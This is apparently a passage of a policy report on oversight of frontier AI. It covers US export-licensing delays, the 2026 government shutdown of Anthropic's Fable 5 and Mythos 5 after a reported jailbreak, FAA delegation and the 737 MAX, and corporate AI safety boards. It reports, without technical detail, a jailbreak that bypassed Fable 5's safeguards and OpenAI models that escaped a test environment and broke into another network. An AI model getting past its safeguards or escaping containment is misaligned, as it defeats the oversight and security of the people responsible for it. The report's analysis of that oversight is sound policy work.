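A staff shortage would delay every application, while a shortage of expertise would mainly delay the technically difficult ones. A policy decision would delay whichever exports the leadership distrusts. The public figures contain some evidence of all three.

Staff losses in 2025 can't explain most of the slowdown, because the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. The GAO found that the division that processes licences and writes export rules had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS processed nearly the same number of applications in 2023 as in 2020, but took 38 days on each instead of 23. Officials told the GAO that new controls on Russia and China had greatly increased their work, which could mean that cases were harder or that staff spent more time on rules. The bureau had not made a full staffing plan since 2016.

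The bureau then lost 101 people, or 19% of its headcount, between 2024 and the time of Bloomberg's report, including at least 15 licensing officers. The average wait rose by only two days, perhaps because the bureau had fewer applications to review. A person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If the average also left out a growing backlog of old cases, the departures had a larger effect than the two-day rise suggests.

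The same departures reduced the bureau's expertise. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licences, several engineers, and nine senior officials with a decade or more at the bureau. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that such officials took unique knowledge with them. Respondents to CSIS's survey complained that BIS had too few people who understood semiconductors. Nobody seems to have counted how often an application stalled because no one could assess the item. The closest official figure is for answering exporters who ask BIS how to classify a product, which is almost purely technical work. In fiscal 2023, BIS took an average of 201 days to answer, more than five times as long as it took to decide a licence application. The delay may reflect a shortage of specialists or just the task's low priority.

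Expertise also matters at the top of the bureau, because its political leaders now make more of the decisions themselves. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reports that an acting head of BIS asked in early 2025 to examine many licences himself. The newsletter's sources said he seemed to know relatively little about export controls and that his reviews caused a large backlog. Bloomberg's sources said his eventual successor, Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, and spending five minutes on each of a hundred would take him over eight hours, so he would have to approve most with little scrutiny or let them wait. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused any backlog.

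Some refusals are openly a matter of policy. The Entity List names foreign companies that generally can't receive controlled US goods without a licence. BIS says the previous administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the list, a practice it calls "rubber-stamping", and that BIS itself granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. This near-blanket refusal need not result from ignorance, because officials put each company on the list for a reason. But an office short of engineers can also apply it easily, since nobody has to work out whether a particular shipment would do harm.

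China-bound applications were slow before this. In fiscal 2022 they took about 77 days, compared with about 40 for all cases. In CSIS's survey, the median wait was 210 days for firms that named China as a main market and 135 days for the other firms, of which there were only seven. Some of the difference must come from the extra care that such exports need. A policy hold probably explains the longest waits better than a lack of expertise does. The general slowdown since 2021 seems to have more to do with the office's workload.

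The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (Meeks and Issa, 2026), a bipartisan House bill, proposes remedies for all of these problems. It is meant to speed up decisions and involve experts more. Under the wording that Meeks (2026) offered as an amendment in June, licensing officers with relevant expertise "shall play an essential role" in reviewing every application. That would make it harder for a political appointee to decide without hearing from an engineer, but the appointee could still hold up the application afterwards. The bill would also require a decision within 90 days, a limit that exporters say BIS already ignores. Its reporting rules might achieve more. According to the bill summary on Congress Docket, BIS would have to tell Congress every quarter how many applications had been pending for 90 days or longer, and why.

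*Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (Global Sanctions, 2026) reports that the committee passed a separate licensing bill in June, partly because of uncertainty over "is-informed" letters. The Commerce Department uses these private letters to tell a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely, and had just used one to stop an AI model.

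### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public because it could help hackers. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

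The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a mandatory licensing requirement. But a later clause left all of agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department could already control exports.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week into the 60 days. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Sources told Lawrence that officials had told the company this launch would be the first test case for the order. The framework did not yet exist, so Anthropic could not have known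 exactly what passing would require.

After Amazon reported its jailbreak, the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the legal basis was most likely a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department require a licence, by private letter, for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

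David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the fullest early account of the government's reasons. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts his claim that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He wrote that the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks based this account on conversations with people inside and outside government, and presented it as what he believed to be true.

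A source close to Anthropic told Lawrence that officials had asked the company to take the model down without giving details of the problem, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly right. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Someone who refuses to withdraw a model on a Friday afternoon may still be willing to fix it the following week, but an official who wanted it offline that evening could easily have noticed only the refusal.

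The two sides also disagreed about what the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a jailbreak-proof model, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied that standard to everyone. On this reading, the government was demanding safeguards that were impossible to bypass. Sacks said the demand was only to fix one particular bypass, and argued that any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious.

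Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in its version of events. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The government's motives were also open to question, because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of its models. Sacks wrote that anyone who linked the two disputes was wrong. The White House may also have had a reason that neither side discussed publicly at first. According to a report cited by Tom's Hardware, it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

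On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, his letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on ways of assessing models' security. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in the letter ending the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

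### Did anyone evaluate the jailbreak?

Members of Congress put this question to Kessler at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said. When a member asked whether BIS had carried out its own analysis, he answered that assessments were handled elsewhere in the Commerce Department, at CAISI, the centre that tests AI models. He added that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off a widely used model on its own, while a company that wants to export a controlled radar can expect officials from four departments to review its application.

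CAISI's testers could have tried the jailbreak in the hours between Amazon's warning and the letter, but public statements from Kessler and Anthropic don't establish whether they did. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence from the government by that Friday evening.

Officials could have run the most useful test quickly, by giving other public models the same task to see whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with at least one rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when it published its statement that night, and it later extended the comparison to eight models. A government tester with Amazon's report could have started the same comparison within hours. Lawrence's sources described the fault very differently, saying Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Publishing the test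 results would have settled which description was right.

The case is weak evidence that the government was unable to evaluate the model, because government testers had worked on the safeguards before launch and tested them again afterwards. It is better evidence of what happens when one office has the power to refuse, another has the ability to test, and no rule requires the first to consult the second.

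There is a good argument for acting first and testing later. Officials can restore a model they shut down by mistake within days, but they can't undo an attack carried out with a dangerous one they left running. An official who thinks there is even a modest chance of a serious attack should therefore accept a short shutdown. This justifies a refusal for about as long as the checking takes, and the controls lasted 18 days.

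It is unclear whether the controls ended because of an evaluation. Anthropic trained a new filter (a "classifier") that blocked Amazon's technique, CAISI tested it, and the government then lifted the controls, as Sacks had said it would. Lutnick also declared the safeguards appropriate, but his conditions all concern Anthropic's future conduct, and none sets a level of performance the safeguards must reach.

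Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. A better filter on Fable 5 can't explain that order. The change for Mythos 5 was that officials had approved a list of American users. Export officials have always made this kind of judgement, and they can do so without knowing much about the technology.

Negotiation seems to have determined when the controls ended, and evaluation was one of the subjects the two sides negotiated. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block harmless requests more often during routine programming. If the original jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the filter inconvenienced users while doing little for security.

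The episode may also make developers and their partners less open. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that AI companies might become less willing to talk to the government about possible weaknesses, or might keep more of their models in-house. Amazon's researchers gave officials the sort of evidence that reviewers need when they can't test a model themselves. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model now has to consider that reporting it could make the model unavailable to everyone, including the company's own customers.

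### Approval without a licence

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and the company told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI permission to release the model broadly, according to a report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

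No order or letter forced OpenAI to wait. Officials had real authority over the release but no formal authority to require approval, whereas a board that approves whatever management proposes has only formal authority. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, calls this arrangement licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Kessler's testimony supports that description. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

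The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but chose not to publish it. On 3 August, five senators wrote to the officials responsible to ask who evaluated models and by what standard, how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators agreed that the government needed to be able to act, and noted that in July OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's network. But they wanted the rules set out in a statute, as did Anthropic.

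Classified tests of hacking ability should be harder to game than published ones, because developers can't easily tune a model to pass a test they have never seen. But if the standard for approval is also secret, developers can't work towards it because they don't know what level of risk officials will accept, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held two companies to the same standard. The government could publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, as examiners usually do.

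### The office that does the testing

CAISI's work mattered more after the June case, but the centre grew weaker. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, an increase almost 18 times CAISI's annual funding. The government hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

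The centre, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders can no longer read them and judge for themselves. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could now soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that the connection will bring it more money and attention. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and the Commerce Department only has to be consulted.

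Developers have offered to make up for some of what the testers lack. As part of the settlement in June, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the government's evaluators during testing, and it will provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This should let officials run tests they would otherwise lack the resources for, but they will also be relying on the applicant's computers and engineers when they decide whether its model is safe.

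## Handing the judgement to the developer: aircraft certification

US regulators have let aircraft makers' own engineers do part of the official checking since the 1920s. No airline can fly a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets federal safety rules. The law allows the agency to delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind that certificate to qualified private individuals, most of whom work for the manufacturer. The FAA's deference to manufacturers is therefore authorized by law, and it is also supervised. Airline deaths fell steeply during the decades of delegation before the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

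### Why the FAA delegates

For most of this history the delegates were individual engineers, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience. The manufacturer nominated and paid them, and the FAA selected, trained and supervised them. Delegates save the agency money, but *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that the knowledge they gain from working on the design matters more. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated nearly all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. FAA staff did not know the system well enough to say what tests it needed.

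The FAA delegated the most work in advanced computer systems, where it was least able to check what delegates did, and the least in familiar fields such as aircraft structures. It had about three delegates for each of its own certification staff in 1980 and 11 in 1992. In 1993, the GAO estimated that delegates were performing 90 to 95% of all regulatory activities.

By the time of the 737 MAX, the FAA had authorised Boeing, as an organisation, to act on its behalf. Boeing ran a unit of employees who did this work, and it chose and paid them. A small FAA office supervised the unit and made the decisions that the agency had kept for itself.

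### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one.

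Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance led designers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in four seconds, and Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that.

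The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs what followed from company and FAA records. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They were concerned, according to their minutes, that presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan. In 2015 a delegate asked whether a single failed sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

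Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and FAA officials who knew nothing of the redesign agreed. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

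Boeing did not analyse how the more powerful version of MCAS might fail. In June 2016 a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted them, and the delegate did not tell the FAA. Chief project engineer Michael Teal, one of the managers who had approved the redesign, later said he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He too had deferred to others, relying on the programme's engineers when he approved the change.

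The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

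### Missing expertise, withheld information and commercial pressure

The FAA initially kept 58 of the project's 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35, according to the Department of Transportation Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). It delegated more as its confidence in the design grew. Although the FAA had formal authority over the whole aircraft, information from Boeing guided its choice of what to keep. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), reporting on an audit by the department's Inspector General, says that the FAA relies on manufacturers to identify significant changes and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

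The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, thought the FAA's engineers would probably have caught the fault if they had seen the whole design. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's report, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS only in fragments, which went to disconnected groups. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents as the design changed. The panel believed that fully informed FAA staff would have demanded a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the rules had never covered. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel made this judgement with hindsight, but it suggests that the FAA lacked information more than competence.

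The FAA did have gaps in expertise. It employed very few specialists in how people interact with machines, and some engineers in its Boeing office had little experience of key parts of the design. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was the FAA's own error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting it, and cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

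Boeing's 2012 test produced evidence against the assumption, and at least four delegates knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to share the result. The department's Inspector General similarly found that Boeing had not disclosed "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

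Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

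House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's urging, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. More expertise at the FAA would not have helped in such cases.

The investigations disagree about how badly the system failed. The House report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, calls the outcome regulatory capture. The Special Committee found the certification system effective, and the experts it interviewed said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. That committee described its approach as collaborative and did not set out to find fault, so it was less likely to turn up an unreported test. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the audit that Gates covered, found that Boeing and the FAA followed the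 established process and that the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. If so, stricter compliance with the same process would not have prevented the crashes, and the rules also needed to require Boeing to disclose more.

### Judging the people who build the aircraft

Downer argues more generally that no outside regulator can fully assess a technology this complex, however many engineers it hires. His example is one of the simpler tests, in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. They have to decide how heavy and how fast the birds should be, and which part of the engine is most vulnerable. The FAA chose 200 knots, arguing that a faster bird would stress the fan blades less. The airline pilots' union doubted this and pointed out that aircraft often fly faster at low altitude. Settling the disagreement takes judgement about how particular blades break, and the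 people with the most experience of those blades work for their manufacturer.

In Downer's account, the FAA replaces a technical question with a social one. It asks which engineers are competent and honest, then relies on their judgement of the aircraft. Downer calls this form of indirect evaluation "second-order" regulation. FAA staff know enough engineering to talk with designers and learn from them which teams other engineers trust. If people who matter have serious doubts about a design, the agency is likely to hear of them.

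The obvious objection is that a delegate answers to both the manufacturer and the regulator. Official reviews have usually replied that both want safe aircraft, since crashes ruin manufacturers. For example, after a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options on the DC-10, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a company that has staked its future on a new model is under pressure to take risks, and certification would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to ensure safety.

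The certification of the 737 MAX fits Downer's description of how the FAA works, but in this case the method failed. Second-order regulation depends on the FAA knowing the delegates and hearing their doubts. Once Boeing chose the delegates and managed them as a unit, the FAA had less opportunity to do either. At least one delegate doubted MCAS in 2016, and those doubts stayed inside Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that delegates be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

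### Does the safety record justify the trust?

Defenders of delegation can point out that flying became much safer under it. The Department of Transportation Special Committee gives the US airline fatality rate as 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 and 0.6 in fiscal 2019, a fall of more than 99%.

Comparing those two years makes the system look better than it is. Fiscal 1996 included the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters, which killed 340 people. Both 737 MAX crashes happened in fiscal 2019, but the figure leaves them out because it counts only US airlines. Some of the improvement also came from better training and air traffic control. Even so, the record is impressive. Downer cites GAO figures showing that failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused only 12.5% of the 120 major accidents with a known cause between 1982 and 1991.

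Trust in manufacturers probably worked because airline flights kept testing their designs. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a design has a fatal crash less than once in 3 million flights, roughly the worldwide average before the MAX was grounded. It needs about 9 million flights without a fatal crash, because a design that crashed exactly that often would have a 5% chance of completing 9 million safely. No test programme could fly that many, but 1,000 aircraft making five flights a day would do it in about five years. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) contrasts aircraft with nuclear reactors, which are far fewer and vary more in design, so their records reveal much less. Aircraft makers also change their designs slowly, so most of what one model's record shows still applies to the next.

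This also explains why the FAA certified the 737 MAX despite the flaws in MCAS. Decades of safe flights in older 737s were good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but not about MCAS, which was new. By presenting MCAS as part of the existing speed trim system, Boeing made the older system's safety record seem to apply to it. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft made this easier because they let reviewers examine each change without fully examining how the changes worked together.

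### What changed after the crashes

The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The faults it listed for correction included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, a technical board independent of the FAA's Boeing office reviewed the new design and found it safe, subject to a list of further actions. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, elsewhere in the process, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which the original approval had misjudged.

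In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates safety findings on critical new features. It also approves new delegates individually, and companies may not interfere with their work or stop them from talking to the agency. Downer's kind of regulation needs the agency to know its delegates and be able to hear from them, and much of the Act restores this. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rules for modified aircraft.

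Boeing has meanwhile regained a different power, the authority to issue the airworthiness certificate that confirms each finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing began issuing some of them again in September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that Boeing's findings on production quality and its own were comparable over eight months, and it let Boeing issue all of the certificates from 20 July 2026. It had also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

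Alternating weeks was a sensible way to check a delegate. The FAA's comparison would have been more convincing if Boeing's staff had not known about it, since people are careful during a trial. The method also works only where the regulator can do the job itself. Inspectors can see whether a factory has followed an approved design, but that would not have caught the original MCAS, which was part of the 737 MAX design approved in 2017.

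### What frontier AI lacks

AI developers hold most of the expertise and data about their models and already do much of the assessment, so the main reason for delegating in aviation also applies to AI. However, AI lacks several of the conditions that kept delegation trustworthy in aviation.

An AI company replaces its leading model within months, often with one that has new abilities, so each model's record is less useful for judging the next one. Common faults can still surface quickly, because millions of people try a new model within days. A regulator could reasonably let developers judge those faults and then check their judgements against complaints. It can't check judgements about rare disasters this way, because there are too few cases and the next model may be able to cause harm that the last one could not.

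The aviation industry also learns from its failures, because crashes are hard to hide. Flight recorders usually survive, and investigators who don't work for the manufacturer publish what they find. When a model helps someone plan an attack, the main evidence may be in the developer's logs, and outsiders may not connect the attack with the model. Learning from accidents also works only if society can survive them. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the country after two crashes, but no regulator can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are already on other people's computers.

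Congress could supply some of the missing conditions by requiring AI developers to disclose unfavourable test results and by giving employees who assess models a protected channel to government. But those employees would also need standards to judge against. Aircraft delegates check a design against detailed rules that engineers have revised over decades of accidents, and the MAX met those rules as the FAA understood them. An AI developer's delegate would often have to decide what counted as safe as well as whether the model met that standard.

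## Safety boards inside AI companies

Some AI developers have put a board above the staff who judge whether a model is safe. The companies designed these boards themselves, and each works differently. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release. Anthropic has a trust that can choose most of its directors but doesn't vote on models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft leave release decisions to their executives.

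### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was leaving as the committee gained the power to delay launches. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has published research on jailbreaks. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. The committee still had four members in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Kolter can probably follow a technical evaluation as well as the people who wrote it, so the committee isn't made up entirely of generalists.

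The committee's authority gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A for-profit public benefit corporation now runs the business under a nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after securing 20 commitments. Under these, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's safety and security actions, and can require changes up to halting a release. When deciding such matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, has checked the company's record on the commitments.

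On paper, this is the strongest veto at the four companies. Nobody outside the company knows its scope, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of a safety and security action. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but in September 2026 every other nonprofit director also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

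The committee's members work part-time. The corporation must supply the nonprofit with the staff it reasonably needs. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone had been hired to help with oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

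The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information had held up a model before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were, or what changed during the delays.

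Most of OpenAI's safety review happens below the board. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. According to OpenAI's 2024 statement on the board's Safety and Security Committee, company leaders brief its members on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee learns about a model from the people who want to release it.

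Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts less directly, through its power to elect a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. At the start of 2026 they were the heads of two global health charities, a national security think tank and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and none was an AI researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left.

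Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, gave directors more to enforce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the third version drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

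A fixed commitment helps a director who can't evaluate the model, because the director can ask whether the company has met the condition and refuse approval if it hasn't, without having to win an argument about machine learning. Under a flexible policy, the same director has to tell people who know far more that they have underestimated the risk. Amodei still has a point, because a condition written years in advance may turn out to require the wrong thing.

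Google and Microsoft keep the decision within management. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework lists internal councils that may have to approve the company's response when a model nears a danger threshold, including Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council. Under the framework Microsoft published that month, staff recommend whether to deploy a high-risk model, and the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide. These reviewers may well understand the models better than an outside director would. But they work for the company seeking approval, and neither framework requires the company to tell the public who took part in a decision, how long they had, or whether they have ever refused approval.

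### From test results to sign-off

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before a government order took it offline. The decision to release it started with tests by Anthropic's own staff, who chose what to measure and interpreted the results. A director who wants to know whether the staff left out an important test has to ask them or find another expert.

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. The tasks were too few and too easy to show the limit of its abilities, but METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement rested partly on a small amount of extra evidence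 from Anthropic, so even a director who trusted only the outside evaluators would have been relying partly on Anthropic's staff. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

Evaluators received more information about the next version. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Someone has to condense material like this into a briefing that a part-time director can absorb, and if that person reports to the chief executive, the board again depends on management.

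Under the scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive, made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they shared the decision, the underlying report and any feedback with the board and the trust. The directors could then object, but only to a decision their chief executive had already made. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and changed how it reviews risk. There is no public record of how long the directors had to review the evidence on Mythos 5 or whether any of them objected.

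The fullest published argument that Mythos 5 was safe is Anthropic's 186-page risk report, which came out on 14 August, more than nine weeks after the release. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust can request an outside review of such a report but had not done so. METR's review of the section on misalignment appeared in October, 19 weeks after the release. Neither document was available to help a director decide in June, though both could inform decisions about later models.

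The sign-off also came after Anthropic's staff had gained access to the model. A veto over releases can't prevent harm from a model that misbehaves inside the company, and it never applies to a model the company doesn't release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers one such model, Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. The report also has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment, so Anthropic does recognise the problem. To control the risk, directors need a role in the decision to deploy a model internally.

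### What directors did not know

OpenAI's earlier board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it removed Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid" with its members. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the company's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes.

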